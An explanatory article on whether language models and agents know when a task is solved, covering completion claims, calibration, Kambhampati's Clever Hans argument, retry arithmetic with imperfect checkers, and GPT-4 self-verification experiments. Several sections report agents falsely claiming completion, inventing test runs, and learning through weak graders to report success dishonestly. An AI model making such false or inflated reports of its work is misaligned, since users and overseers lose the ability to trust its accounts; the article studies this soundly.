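# Whether language models know when a task is solved: outside verification and human judgement in apparent AI success

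## What it means for a model to know that a task is solved

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files or operate a website over many steps. Agents usually decide for themselves when to finish, and they end with a completion claim, which is a message or signal that the task is done. Because this claim can be false, or true only by luck, researchers have begun to measure how reliable such claims are and how much of the apparent success of language models comes from people who check the results and ask again.

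For example, a user asks an agent to fix a program that crashes when it opens a certain file. The agent edits the code and replies that it has fixed the bug. The user runs the program, sees the same error and pastes it back in. The agent writes a second patch and gives the same assurance, but that patch fails too. The third patch works, and the user closes the window. The agent fixed the bug in the sense that it wrote the working patch, but its messages don't show that it knew the task was solved, because they read the same after all three patches. Only the user, who ran the program, had evidence of which patch worked, and the user also decided when to stop.

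### Four things that can come apart

The phrase "knowing that the task is solved" combines at least four claims. First, the result is correct. Second, the model has information that the result is correct, meaning that something in the model, or in what it has seen, differs between its correct and incorrect results. Third, the model reports this information truthfully. Fourth, the model stops because of this information, rather than because its budget ran out or it always stops after one edit.

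The third patch was correct, but if the agent never ran the program, it had little evidence that the patch worked and was still guessing. A report can also be true but uninformative. An agent that ends every task with "done" is right whenever it succeeds, but it says the same thing when it fails.

A model's internal activations can carry information about whether its answer is right that the model does not use to decide when to stop. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often reach a right answer and then carry on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations of six such models at the points where they had written an intermediate answer. The probe could predict fairly well whether that answer was right. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's score was high enough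 saved up to 24% of the tokens (the units of text a model produces) without losing accuracy. Some of the information in the activations may concern the question more than the answer, since a model is more often right on easy questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this early in the reasoning and found that, after accounting for difficulty, activations added little across questions, though they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

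An agent's report can contradict information the agent has. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes agents that do this on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. They read through the stored data, change nothing and then claim completion, even though their own record of actions contains the evidence against the claim.

An agent can also complete a task without recognising that it has finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a simulated house that turns on a lamp as instructed, then keeps moving around. The study ran 1,000 episodes per model and measured how often the house ended in the required state, and how often the agent also finished with a correct report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 achieved the required state in 40.4% of episodes, and did so with a correct report in 37.1%. For InternVL3.5-38B, the figures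 were 39.9% and 17.4%, and it often used up its steps without reporting anything. An ordinary success rate, based only on the final state of the house, would have hidden this gap between the models. The size of the gap may differ for coding agents, which can read error messages, because the agents in this study saw only a camera image and got no confirmation that an action had worked.

### Clever Hans

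Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, is the best-known case of a performer that lacked this kind of knowledge while its audience supplied it. He tapped out answers with his right forefoot: sums with fractions, dates, the spelling of words, the notes of a chord. His owner, von Osten, charged visitors nothing, Hans answered strangers when von Osten was away, and a commission that included a circus manager found no trick. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes tests that Oskar Pfungst and his colleagues ran in the autumn of 1904, varying what the questioner knew. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 when nobody present did. When two people each whispered a number in his ear and asked for the sum, he got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when they repeated the tests knowing the answer. With large blinders on, he was right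 89% of the time if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not. Pfungst traced the effect to small movements that the questioners made without noticing. Hans started tapping when they bent forward after asking, and stopped when they jerked their heads up slightly at the right number. Pfungst wrote that "Hans never knows in advance which tap is to be the final one." When Pfungst asked for 13 and stayed bent until 20, Hans tapped 20.

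The horse Clever Hans could tap his hoof, but he needed a cue from his questioner to know when to stop. A user who tells a model that its program crashed plays the same role as the questioner, although an error message is a much more explicit signal than a twitch of the head. Kambhampati (2024) makes this comparison in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* about people who repeatedly prompt a model when they already know the right answer.

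AI researchers also use the term "Clever Hans effect" for cues within the test questions. *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024) found that simple classifiers using only surface features, such as word counts and readability scores, could predict the correct answers on several of nineteen multiple-choice benchmarks. The paper describes its evidence that language models exploit the same patterns as inconclusive. Pfungst's control would not detect these cues, because they remain in the question whether or not the questioner knows the answer.

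### Checkers and their errors

Judging whether an agent succeeded requires checking more than what it wrote. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, from the outcome, the state the agent leaves behind. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A false success is a claim that the task is complete when the end state fails the task's check. An overclaim is a report of work that the transcript shows the agent did not do, such as a test run that never took place. The two can occur separately. For example, an agent may invent a test run and still deliver a working patch.

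External verification is a check of the result by something other than the model, such as a program, a test suite, a proof checker or a person. In self-verification, the model checks its own result without outside information on whether it is right. If the agent runs the program and reads the error, the check is partly external. Developers also use LLM judges, language models that decide whether another model's work succeeded. These are separate systems, but they may have little evidence beyond the agent's own words. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that judges took a confident closing message as evidence of completion.

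A checker can err in two ways. A false positive is accepting a wrong result, as when a test suite omits the file that makes the program crash. A false negative is rejecting a correct one. Anthropic mentions tasks that ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look in one particular place, so a correct script can fail. A sound verifier never produces a false positive, but soundness alone doesn't make it useful, since a checker that rejected everything would also be sound. Kambhampati reported that models of the GPT-4 generation made both kinds of error when they checked their own solutions.

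When a user keeps asking until a result passes, a false negative leads to another attempt, while a false positive ends the search with a wrong result.

### Calibration and discrimination

Some systems attach a probability to their claim ("80% sure that this works"). Researchers can also extract a score from a model's activations, as Zhang and colleagues did. Such scores have two properties that are easy to confuse.

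Calibration means that stated probabilities of success match actual success rates. About 80 in 100 tasks marked 80% should be solved. A common measure is expected calibration error, for which a perfect score is zero. It groups the tasks by stated probability, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

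Discrimination is the ability to score successes above failures. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random scoring would give about 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. Suppose an agent gives three solved tasks the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two failed tasks 0.8 and 0.5. The success has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

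A model that solves 70 of 100 tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same for the tasks it solved and the tasks it failed. Confidence scores can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. One of the probes that Zhang and colleagues trained on logic puzzles had an AUROC of 0.67 and a calibration error of 0.07 on puzzles of the same kind. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its calibration error rose to 0.31. Good ranking is enough for picking the best of several attempts, but a user deciding whether it is safe to skip the check needs the probability itself to be accurate.

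### Two ways to count false claims

Most agents report that they are done without giving a probability of success. Studies can still compare these reports with the outcomes, but they divide by different totals when calculating rates. The table shows results for a hypothetical agent on 100 tasks.

| | Claims success | Reports failure or makes no claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 78 | 2 | 80 |
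| Task not solved | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The agent failed 20 tasks and claimed success on 12 of them, so it reported 60% of its failures as successes. It claimed success 90 times in total, and about 13% of those claims were false, so its claim precision, the share of completion claims that are true, is about 87%. Both the 60% and 13% figures are correct, and either could appear in a headline.

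The gap between them depends on how often the agent succeeds. A weaker agent that solves only 20 of the 100 tasks, claims all 20, and still reports 60% of its failures as successes would make 68 claims, of which 48 (about 71%) would be false. Claim precision also needs a baseline. An agent that solved the same 80 tasks as the one in the table but always said "done" would have a precision of 80% without giving any information about which tasks it had solved, so the first agent's 87% is a modest improvement over that baseline.

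Published figures show the same spread. *CodeActionBench* (2026), in which models control a robot by writing code, reports false claims of success in 15.0% of failed attempts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 34.2% of those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Its counts imply that about 5% of Astra's claims of success were false, and about 27% of Opus 5's. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* also divides by failed attempts, so its figure of 75.8% for AppWorld agents that signal completion explicitly does not mean that three in four of their claims were false. *From Language to Action* (2026), another study of language models as robot controllers, avoids this ambiguity by giving a full table of believed success against actual success.

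Real data need a separate column for attempts in which the agent made no claim about whether it had solved the task. In *CodeActionBench*, 69 of these attempts hit a budget limit before the agent gave its assessment, so we can't know what it would have been.

### Which tasks have a check

All of these counts depend on someone being able to establish whether the task was solved. This is easy for some tasks. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as an example: it takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid at once. Formal proofs are also easy to check. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program then accepts it only if every step follows. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results from an internal model that also put each argument into Lean. But the program checks only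 whether the formal statement follows, not whether the proof credits earlier work. Scientific American reported complaints from experts that two of the most exciting results used existing ideas from the literature without proper citation. Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose are harder to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents its attempts at the research-level problems in the First Proof challenge, concedes that their correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

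Tests are a partial check on code. They show that a program works in the cases they cover, so their value depends on how much they cover. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. This is true of whether the pages load, but doubtful for safe password storage, which a layperson would not think to check. Tests can also be too strict. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and served the customer better than the expected solution would have, but the evaluation marked it as a failure.

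Other tasks can be checked only by expert judgement, or only very slowly. The post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to treating "hard to verify" as a single category. Wei's example, whether a new diet works, has a definite answer that would take years to find. For a research report there may be no definite answer, because experts can disagree about whether it covers enough, and what counts as complete depends on its purpose. Programs and LLM judges can check parts of the report, such as whether a cited source supports the sentence that cites it. For judging the whole report, Anthropic advises developers to compare their LLM judges frequently with human experts.

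## Why an outside check can make a model look more capable

Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued in 2024 that a model that is only guessing can appear to reason if the user keeps checking its answers and asking again, as the user who needed three patches did.

### The argument

Kambhampati's research group had been testing OpenAI's GPT models on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver lists the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4 solved about 34% of these puzzles in a single attempt. It solved only about 4% when they gave the actions and objects misleading names, which make no difference to a conventional planning program. Other researchers had reported better planning when a user kept pointing out flaws in a plan until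 it worked. Valmeekam and colleagues objected that the users were doing the planning in those conversations.

In Kambhampati's account, the model proposes an answer, and a user who knows the solution, or can recognise one, rejects it if it is wrong and asks for another. The exchange ends when the model produces a right answer, so anyone who reads the conversation afterwards credits the model. But a model with no information about which of its answers was right could have produced the same conversation, because the user made all of those decisions. Kambhampati adds that users can filter answers this way without meaning to, and that the procedure is of doubtful use when the user can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

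He proposes three questions about any success achieved through back-prompting, which means sending an answer back to the model with a verdict, a hint or a request to try again. Does a person or a program do the back-prompting? Who confirms that the final answer is correct? Do the prompts add knowledge about the problem, or only an instruction to try again?

A user who pastes error messages into a chat until a patch works is back-prompting the model by hand. The user also certifies the result, and the pasted errors add knowledge. If a script runs the tests and sends back "failed, try again", the back-prompting is automatic, the tests certify the result, and each prompt adds only a verdict. Kambhampati prefers a third arrangement, LLM-Modulo, in which a sound verifier both writes the criticism and certifies the answer. The guarantee that the answer is correct then comes from the verifier rather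 than the model.

### Retrying with a perfect checker

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each try, the tries are independent and the checker makes no mistakes. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.2, this is 67% after five tries and 89% after ten, even though the model hasn't improved. A program that picks at random from five options also has p = 0.2, so it does equally well. If it avoids options the checker has rejected, it is certain to be right by the fifth try. On a yes-or-no question, any guesser that changes its answer after a rejection is right by the second try.

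Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured this effect in real models. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and recorded coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one try and 56% with 250. The best single-try system at the time fixed 43%. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the very small model Pythia-160M went from 0.27% with one try to 57% with 10,000. Some of its right answers were probably luck, since the grading looked only at the final answer. Luck explains less of the results for the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Brown and colleagues read 105 of its correct solutions to easier word problems and found the working valid in over 90% of them.

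Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the tries is correct, which helps in practice only if someone can identify the correct one. On MATH, Llama's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 tries to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues also tested ways of choosing one answer without knowing which was right, such as taking the most common answer or the one that a separate scoring model rated highest. The largest improvement from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. So for most of the problems that gained a correct answer from the extra tries, that answer was useful only to someone who could already recognise it.

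The formula also overstates what retrying achieves, because some problems are much harder for a model than others. If a model solves half of all problems with probability 0.4 per try and never solves the other half, its average is still 0.2, but ten tries solve only about 50% of the problems, and further tries add almost nothing. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found this pattern in Llama's answers. The model solved an average MATH problem on 27% of its tries, for which the formula predicts 96% after ten. Calculating from each problem's own solve rate gave only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Switching models may not help much either, because Llama and another model, Gemma-7B, tended to fail on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their solve rates.

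*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that this holds in general. For a given average success rate, any spread in difficulty lowers coverage, so the formula gives an upper bound. In the data the paper examines, separate tries at a single problem were close to independent, and nearly all of the dependence came from differences between problems. In a conversation, however, the model reads its own earlier attempts, so its chance of success on the next try may rise if the user's feedback is informative, or fall if the model keeps repeating its first idea.

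### Retrying with a checker that makes mistakes

Now let the checker accept wrong answers with probability f and reject right ones with probability n. With p = 0.2, n = 0.1 and f = 0.3, a thousand tries produce 200 right answers, of which the checker accepts 180, and 800 wrong ones, of which it accepts 240. Only 180 of the 420 accepted answers, or 43%, are right. In general, an accepted answer is right with probability

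p(1 − n) / [p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f].

The number of tries doesn't appear in this expression. Retrying makes the checker more likely to accept something, but it doesn't improve the quality of what it accepts. If f falls to 0.05, the figure rises to 82%.

For a user who stops at the first accepted answer, Iyengar's formula gives the overall chance of ending with a right one. It multiplies the expression above by the chance that the checker accepts anything within the allowed tries. For p = 0.2 the results are:

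| Tries allowed | Perfect checker | n = 0.1, f = 0.05 | n = 0.1, f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% | 40% |
| 10 | 89% | 75% | 43% |
| No limit | 100% | 82% | 43% |

In the last column, the user almost always has an accepted answer after ten tries, but 57% of the time it is wrong. A stronger model that solves the task on its first try half the time would do better without a checker.

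*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) demonstrated this ceiling on short Python exercises from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The study used the benchmarks' original tests to pick solutions and a much larger set of hidden tests to grade them. One exercise asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution turned decimals into whole numbers and still passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced such false positives more often, so several of them could not have matched a single try by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. If the study had also graded the solutions with the original tests, it would have missed these errors.

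The share of false positives also grew with the number of tries. The models solved the easy exercises early, which left hard ones where most of the accepted solutions were wrong. The formula shows the same effect. If p is 0.02 and the checker has f = 0.3, only about 6% of accepted answers are right. Stroebl and colleagues then scored a correct solution as +1 and a false positive as −4. For the four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, the best number of tries was at most five, even with no penalty for extra tries. With a high enough penalty for false positives, it was best not to try at all. How quickly false positives accumulated varied between model families, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

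Both of these 2024 studies used models that are now far behind the best, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. The ceiling still applies wherever a checker accepts some wrong answers. The tests that Brown and colleagues used were also flawed. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. In CodeContests, another benchmark, the tests rejected supposedly correct solutions to 35 of 122 problems. False negatives like these make more tries necessary, and they also lower the ceiling if the checker accepts some wrong answers.

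Adding checkers has limited benefit because they tend to miss the same errors. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, were each accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. A majority vote among judges makes things worse when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. In Iyengar's data, this happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

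### How elaborate prompting brings in the user's judgement

A user can reveal whether an answer is right without saying so. "Are you sure?" contains no information about the problem, but if the user asks it only after wrong answers, the question is a cue to change the answer, and its absence is a cue to stop. One control is to ask the same follow-up question after every answer, right or wrong, and count how many right answers the model abandons. Pfungst used a similar control with the horse Clever Hans when he had people ask questions they couldn't answer themselves, so that they couldn't cue the right answer.

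Hints give away more than a verdict of right or wrong. Suppose the answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. A program that gets only "wrong" after each incorrect guess needs about 500 guesses on average. If it gets "too high" or "too low" instead, it needs at most ten. All of the improvement comes from the replies. A comment on code such as "look at how you handle the empty list" also narrows the search, because only someone who has already located the mistake could write it. An error message from a program narrows the search too, but an agent can get one without the user.

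Users also choose among prompts. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with each. If the scores vary independently, the best prompt will score about 63% on average, by chance. On new tasks it would average 50%. Testing the chosen prompt once on new tasks removes this gain, but people who adjust a prompt until it works on a single task have no new tasks to test it on.

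Finally, the developer chooses which runs to show. If an agent completes a task in 30% of its runs and the developer records three, there is a 66% chance that at least one succeeds and can be used as a demonstration. Even if the demonstration is genuine, viewers will overestimate the agent unless they know about the other two runs.

Readers can do part of the task themselves. Kambhampati gives the example of a wedding plan, which looks complete to someone who doesn't intend to carry it out. If its steps conflict, whoever follows the plan will resolve the conflicts without counting that as a correction.

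### Is checking easier than solving?

If models were good at checking their own answers, they could reject the wrong ones themselves and leave less for the user to do. Many people expect models to be good at this because checking seems easier than solving. In the theory of computation, the formal version of this idea concerns a class of problems known as NP. A program can quickly check a proposed solution to any of these problems, but for many of them nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly.

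*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the idea to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A model that produces an argument has to find steps that fit together, and keeping a long sequence of them coherent is hard for a system that writes one token at a time. Checking an argument is easier because it only requires judging whether the proposed steps are valid.

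*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for models that have only been pretrained, which means trained to imitate a large body of text. A model that generates only valid statements has in effect sorted valid statements from invalid ones. Under certain conditions, the share of errors in what a model generates is therefore at least about twice its error rate at sorting an even mix of valid and invalid statements, so a model that missorts 10% would get at least about 20% of its own statements wrong. But the proof sorts statements by the probability the model assigns to them, which may not match the model's answer when a user asks whether a statement is true. The result also doesn't imply that checking is easy, since a model that has never seen a person's birthday can neither produce the date nor recognise it.

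Kambhampati doubts that any of this transfers to language models. The result about NP concerns algorithms that carry out the check step by step, and a model asked to check a plan doesn't necessarily run such an algorithm. In his account, it retrieves a plausible verdict the same way it retrieved a plausible plan. His group's experiments with GPT-4 were consistent with this, since its accuracy fell when it checked its own answers. He also suspects that people still believe in self-checking because they often try it on tasks such as improving an essay, where nothing can show that the criticism was mistaken.

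His objection does show that we can't draw conclusions about language models directly from complexity theory, but how well a particular model checks answers has to be measured, and the results vary with the task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) mentions an earlier comparison in which Qwen-2 models were no better at checking answers than at generating them on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and another study with cases where models generated better than they checked. It doesn't conclude that checking has no advantage for facts in general. There is less reason to expect a large advantage with facts, because confirming a date often takes the same memory as recalling it.

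*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained three models only to judge their own solutions. Across six benchmarks, they then solved problems about as well as models trained directly on solving, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did better on all six. This suggests that a model's verdicts are related to whatever lets it solve problems. But if the two skills are closely linked, a model could check badly on exactly the problems it solves badly.

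The formula for imperfect checkers shows that filtering raises the accuracy of accepted answers whenever 1 − n is greater than f, meaning the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. A model can meet that condition without being better at checking than at solving, so whether checking is easier than solving may be the wrong question. The condition has to hold for the wrong answers the model actually produces. If the misunderstanding that produced a wrong answer also makes the answer look right, f is close to 1 on those problems, and self-checking will mostly confirm the mistake. A model that rejects many right answers can also run out of tries and end up with fewer successes than if it had kept its first answer.

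### Replies to Kambhampati

The economist Brad DeLong, in *"Clever Hans" at Speed*, accepts the comparison with the horse but draws a more favourable conclusion. Commenting on a post by the economist Arin Dube, he writes that the horse could not add but "Clever-Hans-the-system could". The system included the person whose excitement showed when the horse had tapped the right number of times. DeLong sees language models in the same way, as fast guessers that reach right answers wherever there is a test of correctness. Dube's post is about cases where such tests are missing. He describes researchers with piles of preliminary findings from coding agents, unpublished because it would take too long to become confident in them.

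DeLong's point holds better for a test suite than for the horse. Poundstone's *Horse sense about AI* recounts that von Osten asked Hans for the date of the Friday after a Tuesday the eighth, and Hans tapped eleven times. Hans and von Osten together produced the right answer, but von Osten already knew it, so Hans had contributed nothing he needed. When Pfungst arranged for nobody present to know the answer, they failed. A test suite can show that a patch works without anyone knowing beforehand what the patch should be, so a model and a test suite together can solve problems that neither solves alone. Whether a person in the loop is more like von Osten or the tests depends on whether they could have written the answer themselves.

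People rely on outside checks too. Few programmers would vouch for a long program they had never run, and nobody concludes from this that they can't program. This is a fair objection to requiring a model to recognise success by thought alone. But the programmer decides what to test, reads the output and doesn't claim success until the test passes. An agent that does all of this deserves the same credit, even when the evidence comes from a tool. If a user does it for the agent, the agent should share the credit with the user.

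A source of good candidates is valuable even if it can't recognise them. Kambhampati himself says this, and his group's experiments support it. Valmeekam and colleagues gave plans written by language models to LPG, a conventional planning program that repairs flawed plans. LPG reached a correct plan in far fewer steps from these than from a random or empty plan, so the models' plans were better than arbitrary guesses. Under the retry formula with a perfect checker, a proposer with p = 0.2 needs five tries on average, while a random guesser with a million possibilities needs about a million.

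Making several attempts can also be cheap. Brown and colleagues found that five tries per bug with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite, at less than a third of the cost of one try with GPT-4o, which solved 24.0%. The DeepSeek result relies on tests to identify the successful try. Stroebl and colleagues point out that human-written tests are rarely available in real deployments, where someone would have to write them or trust a model to do so.

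### When claiming success pays better than admitting failure

Besides using checkers to select answers, developers use them to train models by rewarding the outputs that pass. Training with a weak checker can affect how a model reports its own work.

Suppose an agent has failed a task and can either admit it or claim success. The grader detects 30% of false claims. An undetected false claim scores 1 point, a detected one scores 0, and an admission scores 0.5. Claiming success then scores 0.7 on average, more than admitting failure. If a detected false claim instead loses 1 point, the average falls to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and admitting failure scores higher. The two options score the same on average when the penalty is two-thirds of a point.

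The penalty has less effect on an agent that is unsure whether it failed. Let c be the chance that the work is correct, given what the agent has seen, and assume that the grader accepts all true claims. With the 1-point penalty included, claiming success earns c + 0.4(1 − c) on average, which is more than the 0.5 for admitting failure when c is above one in six. A grader that deters knowingly false claims can therefore still reward the agent for claiming success when the work is probably wrong. A generous reward for admitting failure can also discourage effort, because even if the grader catches every error, a reward of 0.5 makes it better to give up at once on any task the agent would solve less than half the time.

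Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Since a guess might be right and abstaining earns nothing, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will, on average, outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimise for these scores are helping confident falsehoods persist.

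They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with probability c of being right scores c − 9(1 − c) on average, which is positive only if c is above 0.9. This works as intended if the grader catches every wrong answer, but it doesn't make up for a poor check. If the grader catches only 30% of wrong answers and marks the rest right, a wrong answer loses 2 points on average instead of 9, and answering raises the expected score once confidence is above about 67%.

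Rewards like these determine which behaviour is rewarded most, but a model may not learn that behaviour in training. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested this by training small models with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. In one task, the model sees a short Python function and says whether it is correct. The answer "correct" always receives a reward of b, because the scoring procedure never runs the tests that could refute it. To answer "buggy", the model must also give an input meant to make the function fail, and it receives r only if the function fails on that input. If the model finds such an input in a share p of cases, the honest answer on a buggy function receives pr on average and the false one receives b. Honesty should therefore survive training when pr/b is above 1. For one of the code models, p was 0.735 before training, so r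 had to be at least 1.36 times b.

The prediction held fairly well in seven set-ups, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics, where "I don't know" was the unchecked reply. The study counted a run as collapsed if it ended with the honest verdict in 20% of cases or fewer. No run that started above 1 collapsed. Runs below 1 tended to, though some just below it recovered because the models got better at producing valid evidence during training. But a higher reward for the honest verdict did not always help. When pr/b was 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

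The models in these experiments were small and gave verdicts on short problems, and agents that report on hours of their own work may respond differently to such rewards. Still, a false report may not mean that a model lacks the true answer. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the model's activations before the training, and it could still recover the true answer from them after honesty had collapsed on the logic puzzles.

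## Experiments on repeated prompting: self-checking compared with an outside check

If Kambhampati is right, a model that keeps revising its answers should improve a lot when an outside checker judges them, and much less when it judges them itself. His research group tested this with a loop of prompts in which they could change only the checker. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) reports the results for a 2023 version of GPT-4.

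### Four puzzles and a loop of prompts

The researchers chose puzzles whose answers a program can check without error. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 1, 1, 4 and 6, one answer is 6 × 4 × 1 × 1. GPT-4 answered 6 / (1/4), which equals 24 but leaves out one of the 1s. The researchers checked these answers with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics.

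The task in graph colouring is to colour a set of points, or vertices, using only a few colours, so that no connection, or edge, joins two vertices of the same colour. A few lines of Python can check this by going through the edges one at a time. The other puzzles were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same puzzle with misleading names. For both, the program VAL checks that every action in the plan is possible and that the plan reaches the goal.

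Each run began with GPT-4 proposing an answer. The researchers then showed GPT-4 this answer in a new prompt and asked whether it was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. If GPT-4 accepted the answer, the run ended. Otherwise, the researchers' script prompted it to try again, with the criticism and all earlier attempts included, for up to 15 rounds. In the comparison runs, SymPy, the edge check or VAL supplied the verdict and the criticism instead. The researchers used 100 problems of each kind.

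In one published run, GPT-4 had to colour a graph with 14 vertices and 17 edges using three colours. Its first colouring gave the same colour to both ends of three edges, those between vertices 9 and 11, 10 and 13, and 11 and 13. GPT-4 rejected this colouring and correctly identified the clash between 9 and 11, but it missed the other two. It also reported a clash between 0 and 3, which have no edge between them.

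The only error in the second colouring was that adjacent vertices 3 and 11 had the same colour, and changing the colour of vertex 3 would have solved the puzzle. GPT-4's check missed this and reported three clashes, all between vertices with no edge between them. The edge-checking program would have identified vertices 3 and 11. GPT-4's next colouring had two real clashes, and after 15 back-prompts it still had no valid colouring.

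### How the choice of checker changed the results

GPT-4's verdicts in that run were all correct, since every colouring it rejected was wrong, but its reasons were bad. In a separate test with 500 proposed colourings, it rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. The table gives these error rates for each puzzle and the share of problems solved under each arrangement.

| | Single prompt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks and reports first error | Program checks, same prompt repeated up to 15 times | Self-check: wrong answers accepted | Self-check: right answers rejected |
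|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

On graph colouring, self-checking reduced GPT-4's success rate from 16% to 2%. The model often had a correct colouring at the start, rejected it, and then produced worse ones until it ran out of rounds. As a checker, it gave the correct verdict on 72% of the colourings, but mainly because most of them were wrong and it rejected almost all of them.

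The exception was Blocksworld, where self-checking raised the success rate from 40% to 55%. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) had reported the same two figures and examined the final plans. GPT-4 had accepted 92 of the 100, but only 54 of those were right. It had accepted 38 of the 45 wrong final plans, or 84%. This rate is higher than the 18.6% in the table because it covers only the plans left at the end of the loop, which stops as soon as GPT-4 accepts one. The 18.6% comes from plans that the researchers gave GPT-4 to judge once. If its errors were independent, a checker that accepts 18.6% of wrong plans would have a 64% chance of accepting at least one of five wrong plans and an 87% chance of accepting at least one of ten.

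Stechly and colleagues also tried asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict. For Game of 24, 98.8% of its verdicts were then correct, and the self-checking loop solved 32% of the problems instead of 3%. The success rate on the other puzzles changed little, and GPT-4 still rejected 60% of correct graph colourings. Even for one model, then, the harm from self-checking depended on the task and the prompt. Checking an answer in Game of 24 takes a short calculation, whereas checking a colouring means keeping track of every edge and comparing the colours at its two ends.

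### Removing the feedback

The gain from an outside program could have come from its verdicts, from its comments on the errors, or from letting GPT-4 see its earlier attempts. To separate these effects, Stechly and colleagues removed the comments and the history. They resent only the original prompt until the program accepted an answer or GPT-4 reached the limit on attempts.

Most of the gain remained when GPT-4 received the same prompt repeatedly without feedback. With 15 tries, it solved 40% of the graph problems, compared with 37% when the program reported the first error each time. In Game of 24, it solved 28% with 15 tries and 42% with 25, compared with 38% with feedback. Repeating the prompt also takes less computation, because the text doesn't grow with each round.

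The researchers also took 15 answers to each problem and chose the most common one, without any checker. This solved 14% of the graph problems, about the same as a single prompt, so multiple answers helped very little until a program picked out the right one. Even with perfect verdicts, the results were well below what the simple retry formula predicts, which is 93% on graph colouring after 15 tries if all the problems are equally hard.

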